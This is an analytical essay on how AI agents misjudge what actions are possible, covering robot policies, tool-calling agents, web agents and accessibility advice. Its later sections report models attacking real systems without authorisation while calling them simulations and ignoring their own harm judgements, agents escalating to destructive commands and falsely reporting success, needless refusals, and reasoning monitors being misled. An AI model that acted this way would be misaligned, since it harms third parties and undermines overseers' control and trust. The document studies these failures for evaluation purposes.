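A VLA usually cannot refuse an instruction in words, so researchers have to infer a refusal from its movements. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) made LIBERO tasks impossible by changing the instructions but not the scene. They ran eight VLAs on each impossible instruction and its original, from the same starting position. If the arm completes the original task in both runs, the VLA has failed to respond to the change.

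Models often completed the original task even when the new instruction was physically impossible for the objects in the scene. π0.5 completed 94.5% of the tasks with the original instructions and still completed the original task 77.2% of the time with the impossible ones. For OpenVLA, the figures were 78.7% and 22.5%. Across the eight models, the impossible instructions lowered completion of the original task by 45 percentage points on average.

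Many of the failures behind this drop were evidently unsuccessful attempts, not refusals. When a model succeeded with the original instruction but failed with the impossible one, the arm still moved 59 to 74% as far towards the original object on average, depending on the model. Its first 20 movements followed much the same path, and its movements were only 13 to 37% smaller. Individual cases varied a lot around these averages. Counting every failure as a correct refusal would have made OpenVLA, the weakest model on the original tasks, look the most careful.

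Prompting models to check the instruction first did not reliably help. With π0-FAST, the prompt mostly disrupted the model rather than making it selective about which instructions to follow. It reduced completion of the original task by 20.8 points when the instruction was impossible and by 38.8 points when it was valid.

The models may have relied on the scene and hardly used the instruction, as OpenVLA-OFT seemed to do in LIBERO-Plus, rather than misjudged what was possible. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them. A better test of a VLA's judgement of affordances would keep a familiar instruction and make the task impossible in the scene, for example by fixing the object to the table.

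An agent may also have to search before it can correctly refuse an instruction. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired each instruction to find an object in a simulated building with one naming a plausible object that wasn't in the specified room. The agent had to go to the room, search it, and report whether the object was there. Their most accurate system reached the right room in 62.6% of all episodes, and both reached it and answered correctly in 41.4%. Once in the right room, it was therefore correct about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

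The test also showed that, in another version of the system, 56% of false refusals occurred because the agent hadn't reached the right room, and 31% because it was unsure what it saw. If an agent looks for a cup in the wrong room and reports that there is none, it has made a navigation error, even though its answer looks like a misjudgement about the cup.

### What a refusal costs

Wrong refusals, like failures, add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and a check catches every step that would fail but also wrongly refuses 2% of the steps that would succeed. The check approves 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 96% of the steps, and all of these succeed. The effect on the whole plan depends on what happens after a refusal.

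| Design | Plans completed |
|---|---|
| No check | 67% |
| Check, and any refusal ends the task | 45% |
| Check, and the planner finds an alternative that works 90% of the time | 92% |

The robot can complete fewer tasks or many more with the same affordance information, depending on how its design uses that information. The middle design might still be the right one near a cliff, where attempting an impossible step is worse than giving up. In a kitchen, most people would probably not want it.

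Few of these tests measure what a planner does after it refuses. *OntoPlan* (2026) comes closest. It records whether a planner given an impossible request asks for clarification or an alternative, plans for the wrong goal, produces a plan that can't run, or returns nothing. However, it includes only ten impossible tasks, and the two older planners in the comparison had no way to ask. A more useful test would pair each impossible task with a nearly identical possible one, include another way to reach the goal in half of the impossible cases, and count how often the planner finds it.

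## How misjudged affordances show up in deployed agents

Nobody has worked out in advance which of a deployed agent's tasks are possible. An observer usually has only a log of the agent's actions, their results and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. In Gaver's terms, an agent can act on a false affordance or miss a hidden one, and these two errors leave different signs in the log.

| Sign in the log | Likely mistake | What else could explain it |
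|---|---|---|
| The same action fails repeatedly | False affordance | A temporary fault, so trying again makes sense |
| The agent reports success, but nothing has changed | False affordance that the agent hasn't noticed | A tool that wrongly reported success |
| The agent never tries a route that was open | Hidden affordance | A good reason to prefer another route |
| The agent refuses a task it could have done | Hidden affordance | A rule against the task |

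Failed actions and false reports are easier to find than missed options, because a log records what an agent did. Someone reading the log will notice that the agent ignored an open route only if they know the route existed.

### Buttons, menus and tools

A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer for someone by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Other software agents call tools, which are programs that run when the model writes a command in a set format. The closest thing either kind of agent has to a body is the set of actions the system will carry out for it, whether or not anyone would approve. If an agent can open a colleague's private folder, the folder affords reading to that agent, just as a low fence affords climbing to a burglar.

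On this definition, buttons and menus are affordances in nearly the full sense. A "Delete" button affords deleting files to an agent with an administrator's account but not to one with a guest account, even if both see the same screen. They usually involve nothing like a body-scaled ratio, because a system normally either accepts a command or rejects it, whereas a step can be slightly too high. This makes it easier to establish which actions are available than it is with stairs, since software can look up whether a button is active.

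*Affora* (2026), a proposal for designing interfaces that suit agents, distinguishes between the painted and declared versions of an interface. People mostly use the painted version, with its text, layout and colours, while agents often work from a declared version, such as a list of the page's interactive elements with their names and roles. *Tactile* (2026) describes what a computer's accessibility data can add to such a list, including whether a button is active, which actions it supports and, once the agent has acted, whether a box is now ticked. This data isn't complete enough for an agent to rely on alone.

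What a page shows and what its code declares can differ. In tests for *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), some advertising banners had buttons that existed only as part of the image. Agents that worked from the page's code never clicked these buttons in ten runs per model, but they did act once the researchers placed a real button element over the image. If the banner worked as a link, the button in the image was a hidden affordance for these agents. Ignoring an advertisement does no harm, but an agent could miss an image-only "Confirm booking" button in the same way.

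*WebRetriever* (2026) gives an example of a false affordance. An agent on a page about Nvidia's shares reasoned that clicking the company's name would open a more detailed page, but the name wasn't a link. Company names on such pages often are links, so this mistake resembles judging whether a particular chair can be sat on from the word "chair" alone.

### Clicks, calls and tasks that cannot work

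Agents often fail to learn from a click that does nothing. In *AgentSynth* (2025), agents repeated the same wrong click several times and tried to save files they had already saved. *UI-CUBE* (2025) reports that agents clicked blank space beside a date in a calendar, and that one agent kept repeating the same failed action. In *AgentHijack* (2026), an agent kept working through its steps on a computer with no network connection. These accounts describe individual cases and common patterns, so they don't establish how often such mistakes happen.

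Some misplaced clicks are errors of aim, not misjudged affordances. In *AgentHijack*, the agent's clicks missed their targets when the screen resolution changed. *HalluClear* (2026) makes a related distinction in its list of agents' errors, between seeing an element that doesn't exist and reasoning badly.

Mistaken tool calls are easier to count. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) defines tool hallucination as calling an unregistered tool, or calling a real tool with arguments it doesn't have. Both are false affordances, and a program can catch them before they run by comparing each call with the list of tools. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated call in 1,931 of 4,398 recorded runs of coding agents (43.9%). The proportion was 46.6% in failed runs and 32.3% in successful ones. This doesn't establish that the calls caused the failures,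 because failed runs may have been longer. Agents can evidently recover from a hallucinated call, since some runs that contained one still succeeded.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* tested nine models on tasks designed to be impossible from the start. To create them, the researchers had three models solve ordinary tasks and then removed every tool that all three had used. People checked 283 of the 1,036 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% of those were impossible with the remaining tools. The models were told to judge feasibility before starting, but the worst, Qwen3.5-9B, wrongly continued with 73.9% of the tasks, about three times as many as the best, GPT-5.5. Continuing used two to five times as much text as stopping early.

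Splitting the work between a model that plans and one that executes lowered the rate to 2.6% for the best pair. The planner has to list what a task requires before the other model acts, which may expose a missing tool. But the 2.6% covers only impossible tasks, so a planner that stopped on every task would score 0%.

The study also reports that models correctly completed many of the impossible tasks, perhaps from memorised answers. But for every model, the published number of correct completions equals the number of tasks it continued, so these figures can't show how many answers were right. In 91 of 100 cases checked by hand, the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. In a log, this looks like an agent reporting success without having changed anything.

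Agents sometimes claim to have finished steps they never performed, a problem common enough that the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) has a category for it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains that impossible tasks help detect these false claims because no valid solution exists, so any reported success must come from a shortcut. When a task is possible, an agent can hide the same shortcut behind passing tests.

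### What agents do when a goal is impossible

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 computer tasks that the models should have questioned or declined. Thirty of these had contradictory or infeasible goals, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte area on a disk that was far too small. On average, the models set out to pursue these goals in 87.4% of cases and fully carried out the undesired action in 28.9%. Claude Opus 4 set out to pursue them least often, in 70.0% of cases, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 96.6%.

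Only about half of the thirty goals were impossible. Others were possible but self-defeating, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone access to them. An agent that does this has correctly judged what the computer affords but missed the point of the request. The researchers also refined the tasks through trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

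The agents' behavior after a failure is more worrying than the rates. When they could not create the oversized disk area through the normal menus, they tried more powerful commands, which sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start. Repeating a useless click wastes time, but responding to a false affordance with stronger actions can do damage, even though the agent's log reads like that of a good problem-solver changing course.

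### Pages designed to mislead

Dark patterns are page designs meant to get users to do what the designer wants. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 600 generated web tasks containing dark patterns and 100 taken from real websites. The dark patterns worked on the agents in 60 to 79% of attempts at the generated tasks, and on people in 31%. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed nearly every task and never produced the unwanted result.

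An automated process had made the generated designs harder after an agent tried them, which could have inflated the agents' rates. But the rates on real websites were similar, at 55 to 71% for agents and 33% for people. The averages below are for the generated tasks and were calculated from the published figures.

| Design | Example | Six agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Pop-ups that make it hard to compare prices | 94% | 44% |
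| Social proof | A notice that many people are viewing an item | 86% | 18% |
| Sneaking | A paid extra that is already ticked | 70% | 55% |
| Urgency | A countdown timer | 69% | 23% |
| Forced action | A page that seems to require an account | 62% | 34% |
| Misdirection | A brightly coloured button for the dearer option | 55% | 23% |

Some of these designs hide what the user can do. Every design in this test was avoidable, so a ticked box for a paid extra could always be unticked, and a page that seemed to require an account always had a way around it. An agent that paid for the extra or created the account had missed a hidden affordance. Other designs, such as a countdown timer or a notice about other shoppers, leave the available actions unchanged but make one more attractive. Agents differed most from people on social proof, which belongs to this second group, so much of their weakness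 lies in choosing what to do rather than noticing what they can do.

Pop-ups can also create false affordances by appearing to offer the next step. In *WAREX* (2025), three models clicked malicious pop-ups in 87 to 98% of 112 tasks. They reported that the task was infeasible at the start in only 2 to 13% of cases and later in 54 to 79%, so they often flagged the problem only after the click.

An agent can also avoid deception only because it can't use the page. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), three agents never fell for one obstructive pop-up, but they also failed the task every time. Counting only harmful outcomes would make them look careful, just as the weak robot policies seemed to refuse impossible instructions.

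A misjudged affordance may not appear as a failure in the agent's log. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that agreed to share a user's information for advertising without asking them. Because the button worked and the agent went on with its task, only someone who knew what the user wanted could tell that anything had gone wrong.

### Accessibility advice and robots in use

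When a model advises a person, the relevant affordances depend on that person's body. A single step at a café door may be manageable for someone who can stand up on crutches but impassable for someone in a powered wheelchair. Huang, Froehlich and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility Scout*, point out that standard accessibility checklists ignore such differences. They warn that this can lead disabled people into danger or restrict them needlessly, which are the harms of false and hidden affordances, respectively.

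The system starts with a photograph of a place and a person's description of their abilities and what they want to do there. GPT-4o breaks this aim into tasks and actions and marks what might prevent them. The person can correct the result, and the system uses the corrections in later scans. In a preliminary study, six wheelchair users compared the model's comments with and without their descriptions, and all six found the personalised comments at least as good. One was pleased that the comments mentioned crutches as well as a wheelchair. Another said his requirements depended on whether he would live in a place permanently or only stay for a while.

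This is evidence that people find the advice relevant, but not that it is correct, because the participants judged photographs without visiting the places. A sensible-sounding comment could still leave out a narrow passage or a lack of turning room, as models often did in CapNav. A better test would record what the system predicted and what happened when the person went there.

Complaints from users would give a biased picture of these errors. Someone who arrives at an impassable door will probably report it, but someone who stays at home because of wrong advice never learns that the visit was possible. One participant said the effort of checking a new place already made her group choose somewhere familiar. Developers would have to look for these missed visits, for instance by asking people with similar abilities to visit a sample of the places the system had rejected.

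Both kinds of sign appeared in field trials of robots. In the butter-delivery tests, one model headed for the stairs and another needlessly refused its task. On the Alpine hikes, the operators' interventions were the clearest record of where the system had failed, but intervening also prevents anyone from seeing what the robot would have done next.

### When a model treats a real system as a simulation

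In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation while taking harmful actions on it.

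The model could recognise evidence that a system was real when it saw each piece separately. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action one at a time, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only about 1%. Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the target was real. This raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It gave up the original route only when it was told outright in a message that the system was on the public internet.

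The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident with the same model in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run with simulated responses so that nobody was at risk. The model continued from a summary of earlier work, which they edited to state that its target was a real person outside the exercise.

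After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to. Six of the seven models in this test frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in three models.

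The models correctly judged that they could reach the systems and change them. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, they even found a hidden affordance, a connection that their instructions said did not exist. But they misdescribed their surroundings, and the harmless practice attack that appeared to be available wasn't. One could call this a false affordance, but only if "attacking harmlessly" counts as a separate action. Every unwelcome result would then be an affordance failure, which would make the term too broad to be useful.

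A better objection is that Gibson counted possibilities for harm as affordances too, so a model that overlooks the damage it can do has missed an affordance. This may fit some of the runs. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs in the replays contained any explicit reasoning about harm. But the objection doesn't explain why models attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that real people would be hurt. If misjudging the surroundings had caused the attacks, correcting the judgement should usually have stopped them.

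The models' reasons for stopping support the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the others in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while the other five mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. A model that stops only when it lacks the means is responding to affordances, so more accurate information about them would not restrain it and might help it succeed.

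The other incidents show that the errors weren't all alike. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its mistake was largely about permission. An internal research model concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised that it wasn't. This case comes closest to a mistake about the surroundings, but the model continued its attack in most replays.

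Most of these failures are therefore better described as errors about consequences and norms, along with biased reading of evidence. The scenario tests were simulations, and several newer models often identified them as likely alignment tests, so their low failure rates may not carry over to real use. The gap between what the models answered and what they did resembles that of patients who can describe an object but not grasp it properly, though the comparison is limited because the patients couldn't make the right movement, whereas the models could have stopped.

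### What to log and measure

A useful log records what the agent expects before each action, the response it receives and the state of the system afterwards. The state needs a separate check because a tool's response can be missing, late or inconsistent with what happened, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes. In the following invented example, an agent has to submit a booking form.

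| Action | Expected result | Response | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press "Submit" | The booking exists | "Request received" | No booking |
| Press "Submit" again | The booking exists | "Request received" | No booking |
| Tell the user that the booking is complete | The user has a booking | None | No booking |

Suppose the form was missing a telephone number. Pressing "Submit" was then a false affordance, and the agent could have filled in the number but never tried. Without the last column, the booking would appear successful in the log.

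The simplest measure is how often actions fail when the agent expected them to work. If the agent also gives probabilities, about nine in ten of the actions it rates as 90% likely to work should succeed. The agent has to record its expectation before acting, because an explanation written afterwards can be made to fit any result.

Refusals need a separate check because, when an agent doesn't act, there is no outcome to show whether it was right to refuse. In *CURA* (2026), the planner states why it suspects a task is infeasible but still writes the best plan it can. Another component then attempts the plan and confirms the suspicion only if the attempt cannot succeed. This produces a prediction and an outcome for the same task. The method is suitable when the suspected problem is a missing menu item, for example, but a task where an attempt could destroy data should be tried only on a copy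 of the system.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) has a scale that can be used to score how an agent responds after repeating a failed action. An agent scores 2 if it acknowledges the repetition and tries to fix it, 1 if it changes course without acknowledging it, and 0 if it repeats the action again. The agents that damaged the virtual computer might have scored well, so the log should also record whether the new action is reversible and whether it goes beyond what the user asked for.

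Comparing expected and actual results will not detect a harmful action that works as the agent expected. When an action affects other people, a reviewer has to check who is affected and whether the agent has permission. The agent's reasoning can mislead this reviewer. Anthropic found that monitors which read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A reviewer should therefore judge the raw results before reading the agent's explanation.
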